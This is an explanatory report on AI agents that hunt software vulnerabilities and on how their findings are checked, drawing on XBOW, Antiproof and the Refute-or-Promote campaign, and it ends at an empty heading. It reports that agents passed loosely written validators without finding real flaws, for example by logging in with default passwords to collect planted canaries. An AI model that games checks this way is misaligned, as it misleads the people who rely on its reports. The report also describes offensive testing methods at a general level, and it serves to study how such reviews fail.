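# AI red-teaming agents in software security: how they work and what their reported results show

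## What AI red-teaming agents do and how a reported flaw is checked

An AI red-teaming agent is an AI system that looks for exploitable flaws in software as an attacker would, but with the owner's permission or under disclosure rules. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, divides the work among agents and checks their output. The tools let the model read source code, run commands or send requests to a website. Companies use these agents on their own products, customers' systems and widely used free software, hoping to fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

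The term "red-teaming" comes from an older practice. A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group of people whom an organisation authorises to imitate an adversary, so that it can see what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Red teams often give the defending staff no warning. In a penetration test, which is narrower, the owner names a target, usually tells its staff, and asks testers to break in and write up the weaknesses they used. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws, under published rules on what people may attack. Because anyone can submit, many of the reports are wrong and somebody has to sort them. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code and argues that some part of it is unsafe, without attacking it.

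An agent can do all of this in one run, reading code like an auditor and then writing an attack like a penetration tester. The larger change is in how much agents find. When Anthropic used its model Claude to search Firefox for bugs, one researcher confirmed the first bug on a separate machine, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team filed a report. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes the same change at Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software and now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year.

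Human testers tend to double-check their findings because they lose a fee or some reputation if they file a false report. An agent has no such stake, so the people who build the harness have to add checks themselves. Many use an adversarial reviewer, which is an agent or program that tries to disprove a reported flaw before anyone acts on it.

These systems can therefore contain both a red-teaming agent, which attacks the software, and an adversarial reviewer, which challenges the agent's findings. If the red-teaming agent fails, a flaw goes undiscovered. The reviewer can fail by accepting a false report or rejecting a true one. Vendors use the word "adversarial" for both jobs, so readers need to check which one a claim about "adversarial testing" refers to. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* covers a different practice with the same name, in which tools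 probe chatbots for bad answers.

### One finding, from suspicion to fix

Suppose an agent reads the code of a free image library that thousands of apps use to open photographs. The first few bytes of every image file contain the image's width, which the library uses to calculate how much memory to set aside. The agent reports that an extremely large width causes the library to set aside too little memory, so the rest of the picture overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this kind of error to take control of the machine.

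At this point the report is a candidate finding, a flaw that an agent has reported but nobody has confirmed. A report needs little evidence to qualify. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a guide to the company's public tally of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software, counts every distinct crash or hypothesis from the model as a candidate. Only the people who run the agent see the candidates, so outsiders learn the total only if the company publishes it, and they can't recount it.

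The next step is reproduction. The agent writes a proof of concept, an input or script that shows the flaw exists by triggering it. In this example, it is an image file with a false width. A person or a validator (an ordinary, non-AI program that checks an agent's evidence) opens the file with a fresh copy of the library, and the library crashes. Anyone with the file could repeat the test, but the finder has good reason to keep it private until the flaw is fixed, so the public usually doesn't see this stage either.

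A crash shows that software breaks, but not that an attacker gains anything. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known flaws, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Even an attack that works may only be using an intended feature. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of web apps for home storage devices, many of which deliberately let their users read any file on the server. Proof that an agent read such a file would therefore not be proof of a vulnerability.

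The maintainers, the people responsible for the software, then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. If they accept it as a security flaw, the candidate becomes a confirmed vulnerability. Their judgment matters because they know what the software is for, which neither the agent nor the validator can establish from a crash, though maintainers can be wrong or too busy to answer. The exchange is usually private, but a company may publish counts from it. On Anthropic's dashboard, "acknowledged by maintainer" means that the maintainer has responded, but not necessarily agreed that the flaw is real.

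Then somebody fixes the library. In open-source software, anyone can see the changed code as soon as it is published, although the note with it may not mention security. In a commercial product or a company's internal system, only the owner knows for certain whether the flaw was fixed. Silvanovich reports that even the question of whether a flaw is fixed often has no plain answer. Project Zero commonly goes back and forth with a vendor several times before they agree, and the question gets harder when the vendor temporarily disables the affected code instead of repairing it.

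The number of vulnerabilities can fall sharply between these stages. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Some of the other reports are recent, some projects have not replied, and Anthropic may not have noticed every fix, so the lack of a known patch does not show that a report is false or that maintainers are neglecting a real flaw. A headline that gives only one of these numbers leaves it unclear whether it counts disclosures or patches.

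### CVE numbers, severity scores and exploitation

If the flaw in the image library is going to be made public, it will probably get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how this works. The finder requests a CVE number from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign them. The authority can reject the request, or it can reserve a number while the details are still private and publish the entry later. A vendor who thinks the flaw isn't real can have the entry marked as disputed.

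The software's supplier is often the authority that gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. Researchers can also be authorities, and some assign identifiers to flaws they found themselves in products that no other authority covers. A CVE therefore means that an authorised organisation judged the evidence reasonable and expected the flaw to become public, but not always that a second party examined the flaw.

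People often judge AI agents by their CVE counts because anyone can look them up, but these counts can understate or overstate the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. The CVE Program tells the authorities that assign CVEs not to number flaws in products that were never publicly available, so an agent that finds fifty flaws in a bank's internal payment system earns no CVEs. A flaw that many products inherit from the same shared code gets a single number. Counts can also be too high, because an authority that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a CVE, whether or not a fix exists. Checking whether an agent's CVEs were real flaws requires opening the entries and seeing what the maintainers did.

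Most entries also carry a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The score NIST uses describes a flaw's innate characteristics and doesn't account for whether anyone runs the image library where strangers can send it files. If a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NIST assumes the worst and scores it 10.0.

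Outside checks on these scores have become rarer. NIST used to add its own score to entries in its National Vulnerability Database even when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already supplied one. In April 2026 it stopped doing this routinely and limited its detailed analysis to priority cases, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). The severity score of a new flaw now more often comes only from whoever submitted it, so it matters who rated the flaws when a company announces a batch of "high-severity" finds. Anthropic's dashboard lists ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer separately, though many findings have only some of the three.

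The last stage is finding out whether criminals exploit the flaw. The main public record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST aims to analyse entries in the catalog within one business day. A listing is good evidence that attackers used the flaw. Because victims may not notice a break-in or may keep quiet about it, a flaw's absence from the catalog is only weak evidence that it wasn't exploited. If the maintainers fix the image library in time and no attack comes, nobody can observe whether a criminal would have found the flaw, so the attacks that red-teaming is meant to prevent can't be counted.

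### Why the public record runs late

Much of this secrecy is deliberate. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maintainer about a flaw first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps handle such reports, defines it as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while somebody mitigates the flaw. CERT/CC also distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the person who reports it. A human researcher often does both, but when an agent finds the flaws, a person usually decides which ones to report.

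For years vendors usually had 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it was published, and AI is now shortening that deadline. Since 2021 Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users a further 30 to install the fix. In November 2026 Silvanovich announced that the team would publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw was fixed. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. One reason is that if one party can find a flaw with AI, others can too. Another is that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting the extra 30 days to publish protects nobody. The new deadlines are the same for flaws of any severity, on the grounds that a severe flaw is no more likely to be found than a mild one.

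Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried about moving faster. They thought that publishing details before they had improved their repair process would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. A strict deadline might also lead them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, or to give up on meeting the deadline. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response to these concerns.

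Within the same week, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) went further, cutting the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Under the policy itself, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. The new windows don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, which Anthropic sends to maintainers who have signed up for them. Details also don't always appear on the written schedule. When it announced the change, Anthropic had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

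A company can therefore announce many findings months before outsiders can examine them. It can partly address this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the full text that nobody can turn back into the text. Anthropic posts these hashes while the findings are still secret. When it later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the finding since, but this doesn't show whether the flaw was real.

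### Precision, recall and the arithmetic of rare flaws

Precision and recall measure how well an agent finds flaws. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the software's real flaws that the agent reported. If software contains 200 flaws and an agent reports 50, of which 40 are real, the agent's precision is 80% and its recall is 20%.

A typical announcement that an agent has found 100 confirmed vulnerabilities isn't enough to calculate its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) or its recall (the share of existing flaws it found). If the agent filed 125 reports, its precision was 80%. If it filed 10,000, its precision was 1%, and people spent a lot of time checking the other 9,900. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Testers can measure it by planting flaws in a program or by using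 old versions of software with flaws that people discovered later. Both methods measure recall only on those particular flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than the undiscovered flaws in current code.

The "true positive rate" on Anthropic's dashboard is the share of findings reviewed by outside firms that those firms confirmed as real. This is a form of precision, although statisticians use "true positive rate" to mean recall. The confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The rate doesn't measure how many flaws Claude missed, and it applies to the unreviewed findings only if they resemble the reviewed ones.

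High precision is hard to reach because flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the person has the disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Even a highly accurate checker can produce mostly false reports when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 100,000 locations where a flaw could sit, 10 of which contain one, and a checker correctly classifies 99% of both flawed and harmless locations. It will flag about 10 real flaws, but also 1% of the 99,990 harmless locations, or about 1,000. A maintainer who receives all the reports will find about one real flaw per hundred.

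If the roughly 1,010 alarms go to a second, equally accurate checker whose mistakes are independent of the first's, it keeps nearly all of the real flaws and 1% of the false alarms, leaving about 10 of each. The table extends this calculation and adds two cases in which the checkers share mistakes.

| Checks | Real flaws kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |
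| Two, fully independent | 9.8 | 10 | 50% | 98% |
| Three, fully independent | 9.7 | 0.1 | 99% | 97% |
| Two, where one false alarm in ten always fools both | 9.8 | 109 | 8% | 98% |
| Two, where both make identical mistakes | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

The gain depends on the checks failing independently, so that a false alarm that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if a comment in the code wrongly states that a function handles untrusted data, every model that reads it may draw the same wrong conclusion, even when instructed to be sceptical. If only a tenth of the false alarms are of this kind, the second check raises precision to 8% instead of 50%. If the checkers make identical mistakes, the second check adds cost without improving precision, and makes the finding look as if two reviewers had confirmed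 it.

This is a reason to use a different kind of check, such as a program that opens the image file and checks for the crash. In 2025 Dolan-Gavitt reported that asking a language model whether a flaw was real gave very high rates of false alarms, so the security company XBOW used ordinary programs to test the evidence. Models have improved a lot since then, and the 99% figure was only illustrative, but a more accurate model must still make different errors from the model it reviews.

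Checking fewer places also raises precision, with less work. Suppose the harness first picks out the 1,000 most suspicious locations, which contain 5 of the 10 flaws. A single 99% check then produces about 5 true alarms and 10 false ones, so precision is roughly 33%, more than thirty times higher than before. Recall falls to about half because the agent never looks at the other five flaws. If a company published only the precision, it would seem to have built a far better agent.

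## XBOW: an agent whose findings are checked by ordinary programs

XBOW is a security company whose agents test websites and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It checks the agents' evidence with ordinary programs where it can. In 2025 it entered its system in bug bounties alongside human researchers and published a breakdown of the results.

A run starts when a customer names a target and supplies whatever logins, documentation or source code it wants to share. The system maps the target's endpoints, the addresses where a server accepts requests. In one engagement, XBOW found 530 endpoints where the customer's team expected 15 to 30. A coordinator then decides what to test and in what order, and directs thousands of agents that attack in parallel. An agent that seems to have broken in passes its evidence to a validator, which has to reproduce the attack. Many targets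 are live systems, so another component reviews each action beforehand and blocks destructive commands. Once the customer installs a fix, XBOW runs the attack again.

The attacking agents can't reliably validate their own findings, even when they can run commands and see the results. Dolan-Gavitt, who works on AI at XBOW, showed an example in which an agent tried to confirm that it could read a server's password file. It read the password file on its own machine instead because of a quoting mistake in its command.

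### How a program can check an attack

The simplest check uses a canary, a hard-to-guess string that XBOW plants where no attacker should be able to reach it. XBOW might put it in a file on the server, outside the folders that the website serves to visitors. If the agent returns the string, it must have accessed the file, and the validator only has to compare two pieces of text. A typical random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so the agent is extremely unlikely to guess it, and the rarity of real flaws barely lowers precision.

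Where XBOW hides the string determines which kind of flaw it can reveal. A string in the database tests for SQL injection, where the site runs an attacker's input as a database command. To test whether an attacker can make the server fetch pages from the company's internal network, XBOW puts the string on a web server that only machines inside that network can reach.

Cross-site scripting needs a different check because this flaw lets an attacker's code run in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site. The agent submits a web address that supposedly triggers the flaw. The validator opens the address in a headless browser, which is controlled by a program and has no visible window, and waits for a pop-up with an agreed message. It also checks that the pop-up came from the target's own site.

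For SQL injection on a site where XBOW can't plant anything, the validator can use response times. The agent supplies two requests that should make the database pause, one for one second and the other for five. The validator sends both requests itself and times the replies. If the second takes about four seconds longer, the database is probably running the agent's commands. Dolan-Gavitt thinks this works well with language models because they adapt. If a site accepts input only in some encoded form, the agent can encode its attack, and nobody has to rewrite the validator.

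Some checks take several steps. In cache poisoning, an attacker tricks a site into storing an error page and serving it to everyone else. The validator sends a normal request ten times to learn what the site usually returns, then sends the agent's altered version, which should produce an error. Finally, it sends the normal request again to see whether the site now returns the error. It runs the whole test on a throwaway copy of the page so that real visitors aren't affected.

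### Which checks need the owner's help

Someone with control of the target has to plant a canary. This is easy with open-source software, because XBOW can run its own copy and use a program to plant the canary. XBOW also lets customers define canaries for their own systems. In a bug bounty, though, XBOW doesn't control the server and has to rely on what it can observe from outside.

The browser check and the cache check lose little reliability when run from outside. Checks for reading files, running commands or injecting database commands become less reliable, because without a planted string the validator has to look for indirect signs. Dolan-Gavitt expects somewhat more false alarms from these checks. The timing test appears to be one of them, since a server can be slow for other reasons.

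The designer of a validator also has to choose how much evidence to require. If an agent reports that it can read any file on a server, a loose check might require one request that returns the server's password file, which Linux machines keep in a standard place. An agent that has found a real flaw can usually do this. But many machines have a similar file, so an agent can pass with one from the wrong machine, as the agent that read its own did, and this lowers precision. A strict check might require a script that takes any filename and returns that file from the server. This is much harder to satisfy by accident, but it lowers recall, because a real flaw is rejected if the agent can't write such a script. Dolan-Gavitt doesn't report how often either error happens, so it's hard to know how many real flaws XBOW's stricter validators reject.

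Agents have also passed badly written validators without finding any flaw in the target. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases, all involving the browser check, in which the programmers had left out a condition, switched off a normal browser protection or accepted too weak a signal. Such loopholes are more troublesome than occasional random errors because a single one can let through any number of false findings. Canaries are fairly resistant to this problem, since an agent can't produce a string it has never seen.

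### Flaws that depend on what the owner intended

A canary can't show whether the owner meant users to reach the place where the agent found it, and some kinds of flaw depend entirely on what the owner intended. If a customer of an online shop can see another person's invoice by changing the invoice number in a web address, security researchers call the flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. In an accounting tool where colleagues share their invoices, seeing someone else's invoice this way would be normal.

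XBOW can plant a string in another user's private profile and check whether the agent retrieves it, but a person has to choose where to put it. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access rules in Redmine, a project management tool. The method works for flaws that reveal secrets, but it is less useful for other errors in business logic (the rules an application is meant to enforce), such as a shop accepting the same discount code twice.

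XBOW gave up on using ordinary programs to check IDORs. In *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, Muñoz (2026) recalls spending about an hour on one suspected IDOR, searching public documentation and asking around to learn what the application was supposed to do. XBOW's first automated version used an AI validator that listed arguments for and against each finding and then decided. It worked better than Muñoz expected, but its decisions relied on guesses about what the application should allow. XBOW then added agents that log in as an administrator, a manager or an ordinary user, browse without attacking anything, and record what each role can do. The validator now compares findings with these records. Muñoz reports that false alarms fell significantly but gives no figures.

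*Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) describes two previously unknown IDORs that the method found in Spree, an open-source framework for online shops. Spree has since patched them.

### The HackerOne rankings

HackerOne hosts companies' bug bounties and ranks the researchers who take part. XBOW was first in the US ranking by late June 2025, Abdullahi reported in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* (2025). In August, Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that XBOW had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter. The company then stopped pursuing the rankings to concentrate on testing customers' software before release.

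XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the number of reports at nearly 1,060 and gives the outcomes below, which add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged (acknowledged, but mostly not taken further) | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

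The figures in the same post contradict its claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Owners had accepted 433 reports (the first two rows of the table) and had yet to decide on 158. Excluding duplicates, they accepted 433 of the 678 reports that had an outcome, or 64%. If every duplicate also described a real flaw, the share of valid reports would be 72%.

These figures probably understate how often XBOW was technically right. Many of the "informative" reports went to programmes whose policies excluded the type of flaw reported, such as cache poisoning or a weakness in another company's software. XBOW withdrew most of the "not applicable" reports.

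For the 90 days before the post, XBOW lists 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports, 885 in total. Owners had accepted only 433 reports in the whole campaign, so this total is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. At least 452 of the 885 were duplicates, rejected or still undecided.

*An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total, 285 vulnerabilities reported by XBOW. New York University, where Dolan-Gavitt teaches, published the article without explaining the count, and no row or obvious combination of rows in XBOW's breakdown gives 285. The figure may cover a shorter period or only some of the accepted reports. XBOW's post is the better source because it shows what happened to the reports, but its total of 1,060 counts submissions and shouldn't be quoted as a number of vulnerabilities.

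The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Waisman drew from the ranking, that an AI can perform at the highest level of security research. A quarterly ranking rewards volume, so a system that attacks thousands of sites at once has an advantage over a person who spends a month on one difficult flaw. XBOW also chose its targets carefully, scoring them on signs such as login forms, visible defences and the number of reachable endpoints, and grouping near-identical sites to avoid wasted effort. Most of the triaged reports went to disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but took no further action. These programmes usually pay nothing, so the best human hunters have less reason to compete in them.

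XBOW calls the findings fully automated, but its own security team also reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company hasn't said how many findings the team held back, so the 64% measures the combined performance of the agents, the validators and the staff. Staff also helped to interpret the programmes' rules, but one programme still removed XBOW because it didn't allow automatic scanners.

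The record is still better evidence than a vendor's own test, because the programme owners had no stake in XBOW's success and accepted 433 reports on systems that the agent attacked from outside. Those reports showed that in 2025 an agent could find real flaws in large numbers. The leaderboard doesn't show whether XBOW was more skilled than the people ranked below it.

### The Docker Hub campaign and later work

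Docker Hub is a public library of packaged software that anyone can download and run, so XBOW could start its own copy of each package and plant canaries in it. The company began with about 25 million repositories and ranked them by downloads, size and other features, while a language model judged whether each looked like a mature web application. The agents then attacked each selected package 100 times with each applicable type of attack. XBOW had to change the default passwords first, because agents otherwise logged in as the administrator and collected the canary, which satisfied the validator without revealing a flaw.

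By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from this campaign. Dolan-Gavitt counted 22 CVEs issued and 154 pending, a total of 176, so a few reports may have led to more than one CVE. Just over half of the reports were for cross-site scripting. About 650 more issues were still unreported, because finding and contacting maintainers was the hardest part to automate. Some maintainers never replied, and those of MapProxy, a server for online maps, hadn't answered after 90 days about a flaw that exposed files on real servers.

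What happened to the rest is mostly unknown. XBOW doesn't appear to have published a later count of the pending reports or the backlog. GCVE's *XBOW*, a contributor page in a public vulnerability database, credits the company with three CVEs, including one in Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect that XBOW found during the HackerOne campaign. Positive Technologies' *Xbow-Security*, a similar page, lists 13 vulnerabilities, including one rated critical and six rated high. Both totals are lower than the 22 CVEs XBOW already had in 2025. The databases evidently miss some credits, perhaps because XBOW's researchers appear under several names, so they can't be used to determine how many pending reports failed.

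In 2026 XBOW has mostly publicised individual flaws in important software. Its *Security Research* posts include one on a flaw in the mail server Exim that let attackers run code without logging in, one on Microsoft's Bing Images, and one on 14 vulnerabilities in SAP's business software that XBOW found with the security firm Onapsis.

The best-documented case is an attack on Google's Chrome browser. It combined three flaws so that opening a web page could run a program on the visitor's computer. Google paid a $250,000 reward for it, the first of that size under rules introduced in April 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) reports that the work took six days in August and cost about $40,000 in charges for an OpenAI model, and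 that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months.

XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected their searches and decided which flaws to combine. The result therefore shows what experts can do with agents, and is weaker evidence of what the product does for a customer who runs it without expert guidance. Google's payment confirms that the attack worked, which a vendor's blog post alone would not.

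### What "zero false positives" can mean

The phrase "zero false positives", from the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, is reasonable in a narrow sense. If a validator has no loopholes and the planted string comes back, the agent did reach that string. But the owner may not regard this as a flaw, the flaw may already be known, and a bounty programme may not accept it. Even when the validator is correct, a programme's staff can waste time on a report that they close as "informative". The phrase also doesn't cover flaws that the agent misses.

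Checking by ordinary programs also applies to fewer kinds of flaw than XBOW's marketing suggests. XBOW's *Vulnerability classification*, part of its current documentation, lists 63 classes of finding. Ordinary programs confirm 15 of them, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and several ways of running commands on a server. AI agents confirm another 39, for which XBOW warns that some false positives are possible. XBOW reports the other 9 for information only and doesn't try to exploit them.

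XBOW makes broader claims in its guide to results, where it tells customers that validated findings have "no false positives", without excepting the classes that AI agents confirm. On its home page, it presents every generally available class as confirmed deterministically, meaning by an ordinary program, but 35 of the 39 classes listed as AI-confirmed in the classification are generally available. The classification is probably the most trustworthy of these documents, because it is the most specific and the least flattering to XBOW. It is also consistent with XBOW's rule for releasing a new attack method, which requires low rates of false positives and false negatives, not zero. IDOR testing is still in preview, and customers have to switch it on.

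The number of classes doesn't show how many findings each kind of check handles. The 15 classes include some of the most common and most damaging flaws, and could account for most of the findings a customer sees. XBOW could show the split by publishing separate results for program-confirmed and AI-confirmed findings.

### Antiproof: generating the attacks and reviewing the checks

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, that applies the planted-string idea to a wider range of software. Language models study known vulnerabilities and write detectors, which are ordinary programs that search source code for similar patterns. The detectors are designed to miss few vulnerabilities, so they raise many false alarms. An agent then tries to prove in two ways that each candidate is real. A proof of vulnerability triggers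 the flaw in a copy of the software specially prepared to crash when the flaw occurs. A proof of exploitability attacks a realistic installation and has to gain something for the attacker, such as access to files or a way past the login.

A small program called an oracle checks the second kind of proof by setting a challenge. To test whether an attack can run code, the oracle generates a secret and puts a script on the server that writes the secret to a particular file when run. If the secret turns up in that file, the attack must have made the server run the script. To test for a login bypass, the oracle places a relay in front of the protected pages, and the relay returns the secret only when a request gets through without a login. Each oracle tests what the attacker gains, whatever flaw made it possible, so a few oracles can cover many kinds of flaw.

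In a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects, the detectors flagged 17,574 candidates. The agents produced 1,212 accepted proofs of vulnerability and 510 accepted proofs of exploitability, and the scan cost $2,828. The researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and they don't report how many passed the review. They had received 12 CVEs when they published in July. The 510 proofs are therefore well-tested candidates, most of which maintainers have not yet judged.

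Antiproof also found 64 of 66 known flaws in older versions of software (97% recall). General-purpose coding agents given 30 minutes per target found 39 on average at best. Antiproof's detectors raised 32,705 candidates, about 500 per target, which would be useless without an automatic check. The test may overstate Antiproof's performance because its makers studied more than 400 CVE reports from the projects in their evaluation. They also acknowledge that it can miss a new type of flaw until it has a detector for it.

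The researchers manually review every oracle and every test installation for ways an agent could pass without a real attack. This takes far less work than reviewing thousands of findings, and it targets the weakness that XBOW's agents exploited in the browser validator. But if the reviewers miss a loophole, the oracle will accept every false proof that uses it.

Antiproof can't yet check cross-site scripting, the largest group in XBOW's Docker Hub reports, because that attack runs in a browser that the attacker may control. A flaw may also be real even though an oracle rejects its proof, because the agent may have failed to build a working attack or the model may have refused to write one. An accepted proof can demonstrate a flaw that a project's maintainers don't consider their responsibility. Shakevsky and colleagues use AI-written descriptions of each project's expected threats to filter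 out such cases, but they don't treat the maintainers' view as final, since attackers have exploited flaws that maintainers had disputed.

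## Agents told to disprove each other's findings: the Refute-or-Promote campaign

Ordinary programs can confirm only some kinds of flaw, so another AI agent has to review many of the findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the most openly documented test of such reviewers, a 31-day campaign that Agarwal ran alone alongside a full-time job. Agents looked for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the official C++ language standard. The AI subscription cost about $250. Agarwal published the working rules and a frank account of the failures. The logs of individual candidate findings are still private because they describe unfixed flaws, so outsiders can't check the totals.

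### How a candidate moves through the stages

The agents start with the latest stable release, because maintainers routinely reject findings in unreleased code. They collect past vulnerabilities in the target and in similar software, and list the parts of the code that developers changed most in the past year. At least three agents then hunt for vulnerabilities in parallel, each with different background material and a different part of the code. Each has to explain why its candidate vulnerability might not be exploitable. After review of one to three candidates, the hunters receive the reasons for each verdict and search again.

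Two rounds of argument follow. In the first, one agent, the advocate, argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and works out an attack. Two adversarial reviewers are told to disprove it, an instruction Agarwal calls a kill mandate. The candidate goes forward only if neither reviewer can refute it from the code and the advocate has a plausible attack. The second round has two advocates and three adversarial reviewers, one of which runs on a more capable model.

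Next, an agent tests the finding by running a proof of concept against the software, on a rented cloud machine if necessary. Agents also challenge the severity score at this stage, and they lowered it in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured. The original scores may have been too high, but agents told to challenge a score will tend to lower it, and Agarwal reports no comparison with the maintainers' own ratings.

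The last agent to review a candidate is the Cross-Model Critic, which comes from a different model family and starts with a short summary and a few places in the code. In the libfuse work, most agents ran on Anthropic's Claude and the critic was OpenAI's Codex. If the critic refutes only part of a claim, the candidate goes back to an earlier stage. Agarwal reviewed the final reports and could overrule the agents.

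### Why some reviewers see only the claim

In the first round, the adversarial reviewers see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. Agarwal wanted to prevent anchoring, where a reviewer who has read a confident explanation checks its steps and misses whatever it left out. In the second round, one reviewer sees the whole discussion and can attack particular steps, another sees only the claim and has to work through the code on its own, and the more capable model sees a selective summary.

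Agarwal gives an example from wolfSSL, an encryption library. Three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A reviewer that hadn't seen their work noticed the error, but it also ran on a more capable model. The example therefore can't show whether the reviewer noticed the error because it hadn't seen the agents' work or because its model was better.

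*Trusting the Tool* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from an experiment in which AI code auditors received false notes in the style of a conventional code scanner. The auditors rejected 70–81% of the notes that wrongly labeled safe code as vulnerable, but only 43–50% of those that wrongly labeled vulnerable code as safe. The ranges reflect disagreement between the two AI models that graded the answers. When the researchers explicitly asked one auditing model to check the notes, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

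This supports both of Agarwal's devices, since auditors often defer to a conclusion they are shown and do so less when told to check it. It also points to a risk that a system with many adversarial reviewers will throw away real flaws. If agents accept a false assurance more easily than a false alarm, a bad argument for dropping a candidate may persuade them more easily than a bad argument for keeping it.

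### What the funnel numbers mean

Agarwal counts about 171 security candidates. The first round rejected about 63% of them, leaving about 63, and the second rejected about 42% of those, leaving about 37. About 36 survived the whole process. By these figures, the practical test and the critic together removed about one candidate. But Agarwal reports that the critic alone rejected about five, and rounding the percentages can't explain the difference.

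Agarwal attributes the discrepancy to totals that combine several waves of work. In two of the campaigns, later waves brought new candidates to the practical test, so more candidates could enter that stage than had left the one before. This could reconcile the figures, but the paper doesn't give the counts for each wave. Agarwal also reconstructed the percentages for each stage by classifying the rejections after the campaign, and nobody repeated the classification to check it.

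The best estimate of the rejection rate comes from the last two targets, wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, where Agarwal applied the finished protocol more uniformly. Reviewers rejected 25 of the 30 candidates there, or 83%, close to the 79% for the whole campaign. With only 30 candidates, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to just over 90%.

Neither percentage measures precision, since a program that rejected 83% of candidates at random would have the same kill rate. Agarwal acknowledges that the study doesn't measure recall either, so some of the roughly 135 rejected candidates may have been real.

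The findings that maintainers accepted are better evidence. The campaign led to four CVEs: two in libfuse, which lets ordinary programs act as file systems on Linux, one in lcms2, and one in the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL CVE was still secret in April 2026. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes without a CVE, including four in OpenSSL, two in libfuse, and two in wolfSSL whose CVE status is disputed. These 12 results are about a third of the 36 survivors. Some of the others were still with maintainers, so the final precision could be much higher than a third, but the paper doesn't trace each survivor to a verdict.

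The paper's headline figure of "36+ outcomes" is a different count that happens to be the same size. It includes findings that are useful to fix but aren't vulnerabilities, namely three compiler bugs and more than 20 defects in written specifications, nearly all of them editorial mistakes in the C++ standard. The C++ committee accepted one substantive correction, and its editors merged five of the editorial ones.

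Agarwal also ran agents on the Chrome browser and on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and the reviewers rejected every candidate. More than 80 agents produced no CVE in Chrome, while about 15 produced two in libfuse, so the choice of target could explain much of the difference between good and bad campaigns. Agarwal also revised the protocol after mistakes, and both libfuse CVEs came before the final version, so they can't be credited to it.

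### Ten reviewers endorse a flaw that didn't exist

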